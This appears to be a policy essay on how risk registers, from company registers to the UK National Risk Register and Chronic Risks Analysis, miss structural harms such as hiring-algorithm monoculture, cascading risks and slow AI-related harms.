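*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a third result, correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are less dramatic than they look because the measure subtracts the actual outcome from each forecast, so a surprising event pushes every model's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

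### What happened to real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on hiring itself. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position then either recommended them or did not. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. Each applicant had a persistent ID, so the researchers could follow people across employers, which the employers' own records don't allow.

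Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied just once. The excess over chance also appeared in the much larger groups who applied to two, three or four positions, so the finding doesn't depend on those 21 people. In a simulation with 939 applicants, every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least some of the vendor's 495 models. But an applicant would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

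Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability, so they can't tell whether the rejections were mistakes. Accurate models would produce the same pattern if some people were unsuited to most of the jobs.

They contrast the vendor's data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every employer was close to what would be expected if employers decided independently. The contrast suggests that sharing a vendor matters, but the earlier researchers made their invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which would make employers' decisions agree more often even without a common vendor. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from the monoculture.

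### If the number of jobs is fixed

The hiring example assumes that each employer accepts everyone its model doesn't reject, as though it had unlimited vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that real employers usually have a set number of jobs to fill. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten of them end up without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. If firms share a ranking, the first firm's runner-up may be the second firm's first choice, but when rankings differ, someone whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job.

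Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of monoculture, and the two positions are compatible. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms together can contain more information about candidates than one of similar quality, but add that a single system built from all of them could do as well. They reject the claim that monoculture leaves more people out of work. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is similarly reassuring about overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

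The 5,000 people in the table are those whom every screening model rejects, and other applicants would take many of the jobs they lose. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with a fixed number of jobs, a shared model made the best-qualified applicants less likely to be hired, but the people who were hired were more likely to get jobs they wanted. The harm would then be largely in who misses out and how badly the jobs are filled, which neither total unemployment nor the sum of the risk scores would show.

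The argument is weaker where nothing is in fixed supply. If every bank's voice recognition fails to recognise the same customer's speech, no other customer gains a place. The argument is also weaker over time, because a model that makes the same mistakes for years keeps excluding the same people, whereas unrelated mistakes would fall on different people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms often change their algorithms, so nobody has to stay at the bottom of a ranking forever. Their reply depends on how often vendors' updates help the people at the bottom, and the results from Toups and colleagues are not encouraging.

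### Harm without a triggering event

A likelihood score assumes an event that may or may not happen, but many gradual harms have no single moment when they happen. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that a catastrophe that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects could also be accumulative, with smaller harms building up until they pass a critical threshold. The conventional view treats such catastrophes as decisive, meaning that a superintelligent AI acts and disaster follows. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, defines such a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". People usually call the smaller harms ethical or social risks, so a register would typically list them in their own rows, without mentioning a catastrophe.

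Likelihood and severity scores can miss a combined harm when each company rates only its own tool. Suppose a court can handle 1,000 extra cases a month, and five companies release AI tools that help people file claims. Each tool adds 250 cases a month. Each company reasonably gives "burden on the courts" a low impact score, since the court could easily absorb its 250 cases. Together the tools add 1,250 cases a month, so the backlog grows by 250 cases every month.

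The likelihood of each company's contribution is 100%, because the filings are already arriving. Its impact is either zero or the whole backlog, depending on whether the assessor assumes that the other four tools exist, and neither answer is wrong. The impact score therefore means little unless the register also records what everyone else is doing, and a standard row has no place for that.

A score can account for harms that accumulate, as long as each additional harm does about as much damage as the last. The phone company's overcharges, for example, are easy to total because three pence a month from ten million customers is £300,000 a month. Adding up harms fails when there is a threshold, as at the court, or when one harm makes people more vulnerable to another.

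It is much less certain whether AI's social harms have thresholds of this kind. A court's capacity can be measured, but nobody knows how much distrust a democracy can absorb, or whether it breaks down at a particular point. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path is a hypothesis about how a catastrophe could happen, and a company can't derive a likelihood from it, but it does give a reason to doubt that the overall risk is low just because each score is low.

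### Adding dependence to the scores

A defender of registers could argue that these problems come from bad scoring, not from listing risks separately. A home insurer keeps a record for each policy but also estimates how many of its houses one storm could damage, because a thousand houses damaged by one storm require very different reserves from a thousand separate kitchen fires. Banks likewise estimate how far their loans might default together. A company could keep its register and add estimates of how the risks in it depend on each other.

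This reply is largely right, and it also affects what a company does about its risks. Cox's follow-up article, *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (2009), showed that working down a ranked list of measures can fail when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Suppose a regulator can afford two of three measures that would each give rejected applicants another route to a job, and one working route is enough. Measures A and B each have a 60% chance of success, but both depend on the same vendor's cooperation, so they succeed or fail together. Measure C has a 50% chance and doesn't involve the vendor. Ranking the measures by their chances selects A and B, which gives a 60% chance that at least one works. Choosing A and C would raise that to 80%. Cox recommends choosing measures as a portfolio, as an investor would choose shares, and says that commonly used scoring systems don't do this.

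The difficulty is getting the data. For the hiring example, an analyst would need:

- the model and version that each employer uses;
- every applicant's result at every employer, linked by person;
- separate evidence of who was qualified;
- the number of vacancies, and whom the employers hired instead.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained linked results from one vendor, under an agreement that gave them access until the end of 2025, but they had no evidence of which applicants were qualified. They note that US employment agencies collect only aggregated, anonymous data, so one person's rejections can't be linked across employers.

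The amount of data needed also grows quickly as the list gets longer. Ten employers form 45 pairs, each with its own correlation, and the 1,725 entries in the MIT repository would form almost 1.5 million. Correlations between pairs don't determine how many people all ten employers reject, because ten yes-or-no decisions can combine in 1,024 ways. Insurers simplify the problem by modelling the common cause, such as a storm, and estimating its effect on each house. The equivalent for AI would be to record the shared model or vendor and estimate what happens to everyone if it fails. That is manageable, although it would miss a blind spot that different vendors' models share.

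Estimates of how risks depend on each other can also be badly wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies had detailed data on individual mortgages and modeled the chance that many would default together. But they relied heavily on records from years when US house prices had mostly risen, and they greatly underestimated that chance. Companies that score AI risks have a much shorter record to work from, and the AI models change every few months.

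## Who owns a risk: evidence from company registers

NIST's template has a field for the owner of each risk, the party accountable for it. ISO's definition of a risk owner adds that this party needs the authority to manage the risk. At the company that might lose a workstation, an IT manager could meet both conditions by ordering staff to encrypt their disks and taking responsibility if they don't. It is much harder to name an owner for a harm that two hundred companies produce together, since nobody has authority over all of them.

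### What an owner is for

Without a named owner, a risk that worries several departments may get no attention from any of them. Margaret Woods studied how large UK organisations deal with this problem and wrote about it in the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation's *Risk&Regulation* (2011). At Birmingham City Council, each directorate mapped its risks and named owners for them, and the council built this into its performance management system. At Tesco, line managers were accountable for risk, and the company expected even shelf fillers to understand that it could lose customers over an empty bread shelf.

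Woods contrasts both with the Royal Bank of Scotland, which the British government had to rescue in 2008. The bank employed specialists in credit, liquidity, insurance, compliance and operational risk but seems to have failed to link their work. Woods warns that directors may then not know what risks their staff are taking, and staff may not know how much they add to the group's overall risk. Assigning each kind of risk to a specialist can therefore leave nobody responsible for how the risks combine.

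The comparison is loose because, as Woods admits, banking is more complex and more tightly regulated than selling groceries. (Tesco's system had limits too. In 2014 the company announced that it had overstated its expected profits by about £250 million.) But a bank can at least fix this problem because its chief executive has authority over all the specialists, while separate companies have no common chief executive.

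### A risk outside the owner's control

Organisations sometimes register risks they can't control. In *One consociate mechanism for the distribution of knowledge*, Anderson analyses the June 2009 risk register of a new university, called "County University" in the paper. The university needed more students to survive, and recruitment was well below plan. Managers rated this risk red. Some of its causes were beyond their control, since educational aspirations in the area were low and the university had not secured full funding to refurbish buildings it had taken over from a college. The responses were to try new courses, run short bursts of marketing, cut spending and lower the targets. Anderson concludes that these could not deal with the causes.

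A register can therefore include a risk that nobody in the organisation controls, if it threatens the organisation. The responses will mostly concern the organisation's own exposure. Lowering the target for student numbers made the university less likely to miss it, but did nothing for local people who might have benefited from a degree.

The colours also depended partly on whether managers had a response under way. A major incident and a failure of quality standards had equivalent likelihood and impact, but managers rated the quality failure green because they were already setting up processes to prevent it. They had not yet started planning for major incidents.

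Anderson argues that managers design a register partly to convince its readers that they have the risks under control. The directors who read it know this, and ask whether managers have listed only the risks they feel able to manage. Managers also have a reason to leave out unlikely risks with little impact, because including them makes a register look careless. Leaving them out is sensible for one university, but it could keep a small harm off the register even though hundreds of other organisations also contribute to it. This evidence comes from one document, so it shows how such pressures can work but not how common they are.

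### Who would own the hiring harm?

In the hiring example, each party controls a different part of the problem.

| Party | Risk it would probably list | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Customers leave because the model misses good candidates | Improve the model; link one person's rejections across employers | Make employers use other methods as well |
| Each employer | The tool misses good candidates | Add a second method or review some rejections | See or change decisions at the other 199 |
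| Regulator | Employers discriminate unlawfully | Investigate and enforce the law | Act on a harm that the law doesn't cover |

The applicants whom every employer rejects are missing from the table because they don't keep a register.

The vendor has the data and every employer uses its model, so it looks like the best owner of the risk. But it is unlikely to list its own growing market share as a risk, even though the model's popularity causes part of the harm. A regulator could make the biggest difference, for example by requiring the vendor to report how many people are rejected by all its customers, but the regulator would probably need new powers first.

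Contracts can settle who owns some risks. *What's Wrong with Enterprise Risk Management?* (Fraser, Quail and Simkins, 2024) points out that an outsourcing contract allocates risks as well as work and money, so the two parties should identify the risks and explicitly assign them. The vendor and an employer could do this for legal claims or inaccurate scores. But each of the two hundred contracts would be between the vendor and one employer. None would naturally cover a person whom all two hundred employers reject, and that person isn't a party to any of them.

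### Power on the links between firms

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues that this gap comes from the design of corporate risk management. He criticises enterprise risk management (ERM), the attempt to manage all of an organisation's risks together, which spread from the mid-1990s. Risk&Regulation's *Financial Crisis special* (2008) published a short version of his argument. Power (2009) developed it in *The risk management of nothing*, an accounting journal article that describes ERM as a practice that preserves the boundaries between organisations and follows the logic of the audit trail.

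ERM is based on accounting and internal controls, so its practitioners tend to produce documents. An auditor can check that a risk has an owner, a control and a recent review date, but it is much harder to check whether managers have seriously imagined their business model failing. Imagining this is also uncomfortable. Power therefore expects routine paperwork to crowd out such thinking. The 2008 version mentions a suggestion that firms spend 20 hours on compliance for every hour on imaginative scenarios, though Power says the claim needs further investigation.

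Links between firms are especially easy to overlook because no single firm's documents cover them. Before 2008, banks had highly developed systems for managing their own risks, but these revealed little about how much the banks depended on one another, and lending between them then froze. In the 2011 magazine from the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation, Power calls it "the fallacy of individualism" to assume that making each institution safe makes the whole system safe. He criticises risk registers specifically, saying that their simple designs "necessarily obscure" how risks connect. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* quotes the 2009 paper as saying that ERM systems "cannot represent embeddedness in the sense of interconnectedness".

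In the 2011 essay, Power also observes that regulators ask banks to define their "risk appetite", the amount of risk they are willing to take, although the public ultimately bore the risk and had no say. Rejected applicants in the hiring example are in much the same position. Power also argues that firms anxious to avoid blame adopted similar risk management systems, and that this loss of diversity was itself an enormous risk. If so, two hundred employers could share a blind spot in their registers as well as in their hiring model.

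These essays rest on argument, with the financial crisis as the main example, rather than on case studies, interviews or data. Power writes in the 2008 version that the question requires careful empirical investigation, and admits in the 2011 essay that the book it introduces neglects the details of how organisations work.

Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, tested Power's related claim that risk measurement keeps expanding even when it fails. The study combined detailed cases of two banks with 53 interviews at five others. One case-study bank kept extending measurement to more risks despite repeated internal crises, while the other limited measurement and used scenarios and expert opinion for what it couldn't measure. So the expansion isn't inevitable, but the study concerns how banks manage their own risks and does little to answer Power's point about the links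 between banks. Power has since taken a milder view of practitioners, describing them in *Artefacts of risk management* as sometimes resisting the pressure to make everything auditable and sometimes giving in to it.

### Drummond on the illusion of control

In *MIS and Illusions of Control*, a paper on management information systems (MIS), Drummond (2011) argues that managers may mistake a register for the reality it represents. Drummond compares this to metonymy, in which a part stands for the whole, as when a farmer who needs workers asks for more hands. A high-level register covers only part of an organisation's situation. Managers who use one diligently should in theory rarely get an unpleasant surprise, but Drummond argues that they may come to believe they control the situation when they control only the list.

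An employer's board could make this mistake if the hiring model's row in its risk register turned from amber to green after the vendor reduced the error rate. Results from Toups and colleagues suggest that the improvement might not help applicants whom every employer rejects.

Drummond's discussion paper uses high-level registers to demonstrate its argument and draws on sociology and psychology to explain why managers might be misled. The *Journal of Information Technology* published it in 2011 (volume 26, issue 4) as a debate piece with replies, including one by Alexander Budzier whose title contains the phrase "managing risk is managing discourse not tools". Anderson's study complicates the argument, because its directors asked what was missing from the list and so hadn't entirely confused it with reality. There was little other evidence at the time. In *Redesigning risk frameworks and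 registers to support the assessment and communication*, Donnelly, Clement and colleagues (2012) noted that researchers had rarely studied how companies develop registers or what effect they have. The illusion Drummond describes is therefore plausible, but its frequency is unknown.

### Lists that start discussions

*Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2016) defends lists and risk maps as a way to get people talking. It draws on seven case studies, including one of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999. One disappeared because engineers supplied figures in feet and pounds when NASA required metric units. Kaplan and Mikes report that the laboratory's risk staff had concentrated on quality-control checklists and overlooked errors that built up in separate departments.

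The laboratory hired Gentry Lee to fix this, and he still began each project with a list. He told engineers to write down everything risky, make a plan for each item and watch how the plan changed. But experts then challenged the project team at review meetings. At Hydro One, a Canadian power company, the chief risk officer held workshops throughout the year, met each senior executive twice a year and helped allocate money according to risk. LEGO brought together staff from design, supply and customer relations because each group's work depended heavily on the others'.

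The unit mix-up is a small example of an emergent harm, since a calculation could be correct in its own units and still be disastrous for another team. Talking across departments is a good way to catch such errors. But Kaplan and Mikes chose organisations whose programmes had lasted at least five years with top management's support, so their cases can't show how often this approach fails. They also concede that academic studies have yet to confirm whether risk management adds value.

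Their diagnosis fits structural harms less well. From research on past disasters, they conclude that somebody usually had the crucial information beforehand and that the bigger problem was failing to act on it. In the hiring example, no employer has the information. A workshop at one of them wouldn't reveal the other 199 rejections unless someone thought to ask the vendor who else uses the model. (That would be a cheap question, and a good workshop might well produce it.)

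A firm can also reduce its own risk by passing it to someone else. Kaplan and Mikes describe firms that realised during the financial crisis that the market for certain debt-based securities was about to collapse, and sold theirs to trading partners who didn't yet know. Each seller could have marked the risk as reduced in its register, although the losses had only moved to the buyers. Kaplan and Mikes want managers to discuss such conflicts openly before deciding, but the firm that gains from the sale would still make the decision.

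Another defence is that a register was never meant to manage risk on its own. GRC Report's *The Problem With Risk Registers in Modern ERM* argues that neither of the two main standards, ISO 31000 and the COSO framework, supports using a standalone list as the foundation of risk management. ISO defines a register only as a record, and COSO, a group of US accounting and auditing bodies, defines enterprise risk management as a process that managers apply when they set strategy. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2020) similarly says that registers are a place to record things and "not a good place to drive action", and that staff fill them out because the risk department tells them to.

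This is a fair reply to Drummond, who describes managers misusing the list. It is a weaker reply to Power, because the COSO process looks for events "that may affect the entity", and ISO defines risk by its effect on objectives, in practice the organisation's own. A company could follow both standards fully and still pay little attention to harms it produces jointly with others. Experienced practitioners also recognise part of the problem. Fraser and Quail both worked on risk management at Hydro One, and *What's Wrong with Enterprise Risk Management?* lists "treating risks as discrete items" and unclear roles among seven common failings.

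### Liability and what companies write down

A company that understood its part in a structural harm might still prefer not to record it. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) offers a legal explanation. Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would also collect and share records, but eight years later they have done so less than he wanted. People who sue a company for damages must show they were harmed, and US courts can order the company to hand over internal documents. A frank account of what went wrong would therefore help the plaintiffs' lawyers as well as the company's engineers. McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the result.

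Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes about flaws in a model. He advises companies to collect incident information internally and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This may well make products safer, but the requirements could leave out a structural harm. A vendor's finding that its model shuts the same people out of an industry might become "reduce wrongful rejections by 10%", which engineers could achieve without helping any of those people. Complaints won't reveal the harm either, since applicants probably don't know that the employers share a model.

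However, a company probably takes a bigger legal risk by recording an injury it clearly caused than by noting that competition has weakened safety testing across the industry. Fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't necessarily lead companies to record single events rather than structural harms. Lawsuits can also bring gradual harms to light, as the social media trial did. McGregor bases his account on his experience running the database and advising researchers and governments. He doesn't estimate how much companies leave out.

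McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting reports of AI security incidents. Security specialists have shared information about software weaknesses for decades, and people broadly accept that this benefits both companies and the public. Collecting records of harm is politically harder because it could increase powerful companies' liabilities. Governments could cover other safety incidents later, once they had built the capacity. McGregor is more hopeful about H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would define a wider range of terms, including hazards and failures, and create a path to federal reporting.

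Starting with security is a reasonable political judgement, but it would leave most structural harms until last. A security incident typically involves an attacker or a weakness in a particular system, whereas the hiring harm could occur without an attacker, even if the model works as its vendor intended.

### From a public list to a company register

Entries in public AI risk repositories have no owners or targets, so some of these criticisms apply only once a company builds a register from one. Suppose an AI developer copies "competitive dynamics" from the MIT repository. The entry needs an owner, but no employee has authority over rival developers. The company might drop the entry, or narrow it to "competitive pressure shortens our safety testing" and assign it to the head of testing. The narrower version is useful because somebody can act on it, but it no longer covers testing at rival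 companies or the pressure that the company's own releases put on them.

| Criticism | Made by | Public AI repositories | Company registers built from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on one organisation | Power | Doesn't apply, since they include risks to society and across industries | Applies |
| Preference for what auditors can check | Power | Mostly doesn't apply, since there are no owners or controls to audit | Applies, especially if staff use the repository as a checklist |
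| Missing links between risks | Power; Fraser, Quail and Simkins | Applies to MIT's, which doesn't capture interactions | Applies |
| Mistaking the part for the whole | Drummond | Partly applies: readers may think the list is complete, but it gives them no reason to think the risks are under control | Applies |
| Pressure to list manageable risks | Anderson | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Reluctance to document harm | McGregor | Barely applies to risks taken from published papers, but incident databases miss what companies keep private | Applies |

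## Slow and linked risks in national registers

A government can look across companies and industries, demand information from firms, and act for people who are not customers of any of them. A national risk register should therefore be a good place to find harms that many organisations produce together. The United Kingdom's register is a good test because a parliamentary committee, a group of engineers and a public inquiry have criticised it in print. In 2025 the government also published a second list, for slow risks, which includes AI.

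The main list is the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document in which departments assess the most serious risks to the country. The National Risk Register is its public version. The 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from wildfires to the loss of every transatlantic telecommunications cable.

### How a risk becomes a scenario

A pandemic might kill a hundred people or a million, so one score can't cover every possibility. Departments therefore score one version of each risk, the "reasonable worst-case scenario". The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes how each department looks for risks in its own policy area and writes a scenario for each, which outside experts then challenge. The department then fills in a template, and chief scientific advisers and ministers approve the result. The scenario lies somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst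 imaginable one, and choosing the point is a matter of judgement.

Under guidance that the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, departments should provide a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". The problems listed in the guidance include descriptions too specific to assess and risks with too little evidence. Diffuse harms will often have the second problem, because people don't collect evidence on losses they haven't noticed.

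Assessors then score the scenario. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the bands for likelihood and some examples for impact:

| Score | Chance of happening at least once | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
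| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The period is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, and five years for all other risks. Assessors score impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and security, and combine the scores into one number.

Several features of this method favour sudden events. The deaths must be directly attributable to "the incident", and "at least once" makes little sense for something that already happens a little every day. A short horizon also makes it hard to see a risk growing. Suppose one kind of disaster has a 0.1% chance each year and always will, while another has the same chance now but will reach 1% a year within two decades. Both have about a 0.5% chance of happening over the next five years, so both score 2.

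The register lists poor air quality, but only as an acute risk, meaning an episode of heavy pollution. British health officials estimate that long-term exposure to polluted air contributes to tens of thousands of deaths a year. That is far above the threshold for the top score, but these deaths don't result from a single incident.

It makes sense for the register to focus on sudden events because it exists mainly for emergency planners. They use the scenarios to work out what many disasters have in common, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, and prepare for those consequences whatever the cause. A hospital needs much the same extra beds after a train crash as after an explosion, but it can't prepare that way for a slow decline in public trust. The focus on sudden events becomes a problem when ministers treat the register as a complete list of the country's risks.

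### Three different faults

Covid-19 showed what can go wrong when planners rely on a single scenario. The 2017 register gave pandemic influenza and "emerging infectious diseases", a group that included new coronaviruses, the same likelihood score of four out of five. In the influenza scenario, up to half the population would fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. In the other scenario, several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die. The committee's chair, opening a House of Lords (2023) debate on its report, compared the 100 deaths with some 211,000 from Covid-19, about 2,000 times as many.

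Officials had considered a worse case in 2016, when they ran Exercise Alice, which simulated a large outbreak of the coronavirus MERS and raised questions about quarantine, self-isolation and protective equipment. But Roger Hargreaves, who ran the secretariat in charge of the assessment, told the House of Lords committee that there was "absolute consensus" that a pandemic meant influenza. The government has since argued that a plan for influenza overlaps considerably with a plan for any disease that spreads easily through the air. The plans do overlap on hospital beds, but they overlap less on testing and isolation, which matter more when there is still a chance of stopping the spread.

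The second fault concerns risks that trigger one another. Each risk has a lead department. The health department led on pandemics, but a pandemic also closes schools and courts, which that department doesn't run. One witness told the committee that some other departments had done almost no planning for the predictable problems a pandemic would cause. The secretariat in the Cabinet Office (the department that coordinates the others) had no power to audit their plans. The committee concluded that the assessment failed to account for "interconnected or cascading risks".

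Slow risks were the third. At the time, the assessment looked only two years ahead. Hargreaves defended this, saying that a shorter period allows a more detailed account of each risk. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee cited growing antibiotic resistance and the collapse of ice sheets as examples of extreme risks that build slowly. It then defined an extreme risk as a kind of "high-impact event", which suggests that even people trying to account for slow risks find it hard to stop thinking of risks as events.

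Each fault needs its own remedy. Planning for ten pandemic scenarios instead of one would still have left the education department without a plan for closed schools. A complete map of everything a pandemic disrupts would not have corrected the figure of 100 deaths. Neither change would have addressed antibiotic resistance, which gradually makes ordinary infections more dangerous even without an outbreak.

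Two other reviews examined much the same issues. In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked engineers to examine the method behind the 2019 assessment. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* presents the lessons, with 17 case studies from industry and government. The Covid-19 Inquiry published the report on its first module, about preparedness, in July 2024.

| Fault | House of Lords committee | Royal Academy of Engineering | Covid-19 Inquiry |
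|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario per risk | Stop preparing for single scenarios in isolation; build general resilience | Consider a range of scenarios | Stop relying on a single worst case |
| Risks that trigger one another | Account for cascades | Bring risk owners together to find dependencies | Analyse how combined risks make an emergency worse |
| Slow risks | Look beyond two years | Review each risk as often as it changes; map how slow and sudden risks interact | Assess long-term risks alongside short-term ones |

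In one of the engineers' examples, the operator of Britain's electricity system publishes four scenarios for energy supply and demand up to 2050, which differ in how fast the country cuts carbon emissions and how much people change their behaviour. Planners can look for investments that would make sense in all four. The engineers also recommended paying less attention to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness, which would help with slow risks.

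### What changed and what didn't

In its reply to the committee, the UK Government defended its "single, consistent methodology". A common scale does let planners compare a flood with a terrorist attack, but the government still changed the method. The Royal Academy of Engineering reports that the government adopted many of its recommendations in the next round of assessment. By 2025, the government was assessing non-malicious risks over five years, and departments were updating entries as evidence arrived instead of waiting for a revision every two years.

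The reliance on single scenarios has lasted longest. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from July 2026, the government was still reviewing the method so that it would "consider multiple risk-scenarios", with changes due from 2027. That is more than five years after the committee reported. (The pandemic scenario itself has improved. It no longer assumes influenza, and the planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread.)

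A new edition of the register came out on the same day as the progress report. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 standalone risks and "8 linked scenarios". Some risks on the register's matrix have several lettered versions, such as three kinds of flooding, and these add exactly eight entries to the total. The links therefore seem to join versions of the same risk rather than show that one risk sets off another, so they probably don't fix the second fault.

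There has been more progress on linked risks elsewhere. The guide describes how a national power failure could knock out water, communications and transport in a "domino effect". The Cabinet Office is setting up independent panels to examine plans for crises that affect the whole system, and tested the idea in December 2025. According to the UK Government's (2025) update on the Inquiry's recommendations, the Cabinet Office has also taken a stronger leading role on such risks and co-chairs some of the boards that oversee them with the lead department. The Inquiry wanted the government to abolish the lead-department system for these emergencies, but the government kept it, so each risk still has one main owner.

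The 2026 register adds an entry for a "digital resilience failure", which Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes as a mass outage like CrowdStrike's. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed millions of computers around the world and grounded flights. Each airline or hospital had made a reasonable choice of supplier, but the failure was so large because they had chosen the same one. The entry is particularly relevant to structural harm because it closely resembles the hiring example, in which many organisations also depend on one vendor. Although the outage happened in a day and made the news everywhere, the scenario got its own entry only after an actual case.

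Other additions also focus on sudden harm. The 2026 edition adds an entry for significant disruption to the criminal justice system, which the guide presents as a response to possible "sudden strain on essential services". A court backlog that grew by a few hundred cases a month would not fit that description.

### A separate list for slow risks

The public register included slow risks in 2020 but dropped them from the next edition, in 2023. The Cabinet Office said it left them out to make the register more usable and would assess them through a separate process. This was the government's first response to the complaint that it neglected slow risks. The document that replaced those entries was still classified in January 2025, when the new register gave only the names of the slow risks.

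The UK Government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It covers 26 "chronic" risks, meaning long-term challenges that erode the economy, communities, security or people's way of life. One risk, the use of end-to-end encryption, has no chapter because officials were still reviewing it. The analysts judged that probability and impact scores work less well for systemic, enduring risks. They gathered evidence, ran workshops about possible futures and mapped which risks were likely to affect each other.

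Each chapter defines the risk, summarises the evidence and describes how things might develop in the short and longer term. A diagram shows examples of how the risk connects to other chronic and acute risks. The chapters give no impact score or likelihood and have no field for an owner. They list mitigations only as examples, and the introduction warns that these "may not represent current government policy".

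The mapping produced some findings that a plain list could not. The dominance of a few technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. Acting on the rest of the list is therefore unlikely to reduce it much, and the government would have to tackle it directly. By contrast, many risks contribute to harm to vulnerable people, which causes few others, so the analysts recommend acting on its causes.

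However, counts of links need the same caution as counts of entries. Threats from hostile states have the most connections of any chronic risk, largely because they feed into 11 acute risks. The acute register has separate entries for attacks on gas, electricity, fuel and nuclear sites, so part of that lead may come from how finely its compilers divided attacks. Every arrow also counts equally, however strong the effect. Readers can use the map to find questions to ask about a risk, but it is a poor guide to which risk matters most.

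### Where AI appears

No entry in the 2025 acute register is about AI itself. The explanation of chronic risks mentions AI as something that could spread misinformation or, if the country handled it badly, make the economy less competitive. The 2026 guide also classes AI as a chronic risk, one that makes acute risks worse, mainly because attackers can use it to launch cyber attacks faster and with less skill.

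In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister replied that the analysis of chronic risks covers the challenges AI poses, and that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control (Jarvis, 2026). This division is odd. AI as a whole may be a long-term challenge, but a sudden loss of control over a powerful system would be a discrete event requiring an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk.

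The chronic analysis does cover structural harms from AI. Its AI chapter mentions a few companies' control of the market, a shrinking tax base if fewer people have jobs, and an arms race that makes it harder for countries to agree on rules. It also links AI to seven other risks, including fraud, disinformation and biological weapons. In one of these links, big technology companies gain power because they own most of the leading AI tools. According to the chapter on those companies, their dominance also gives them more money to develop AI. A reader has to put two diagrams together to see that these effects reinforce each other.

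The word "chronic" also suggests that a risk can wait, which is a poor fit for AI. The government describes the analysis as a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. Parts of the current analysis were already old when it came out. It cites a 2023 review for its claim that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. The engineers had recommended reviewing a risk more often when technology and society change it faster. The government now does this for floods and power cuts by continuously updating its assessment of acute risks, but it has made no such arrangement for the AI chapter.

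### What a map of links can lead to

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, has studied links between risks for much longer. Its yearly reports have often included a network diagram showing which risks experts think drive others. For the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 experts gave their views on risks in 2026, 2028 and 2036. Using three dates is an advantage over a single five-year horizon. Besides a diagram, the report has six longer studies of how particular risks connect. The Forum also asked over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to name the most severe threats to their own countries. But the results are opinions, and the Forum cannot make anyone act on them.

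A narrower British exercise led to more follow-up work. Loss of biodiversity is one of the 26 chronic risks, and within a year the government had also published a separate assessment of how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten national security. According to the Cabinet Office, officials then commissioned a three-year research programme on indicators, early warnings and how damage to nature turns into risks for the country. Research alone won't protect ecosystems, but if the programme works, somebody will be measuring a slow harm before it becomes an emergency. Officials could use the same method to follow one chain from AI to its effects.

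There are some signs that people use the chronic list too. NHS England and the health department compared their own top risks with it. The 2026 guide also describes a duty that connects the two lists. Whenever departments update an acute risk, they must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in it and make it worse. This partly fixes the second fault, because the owner of the "cyber attack" risk now has to think about AI.

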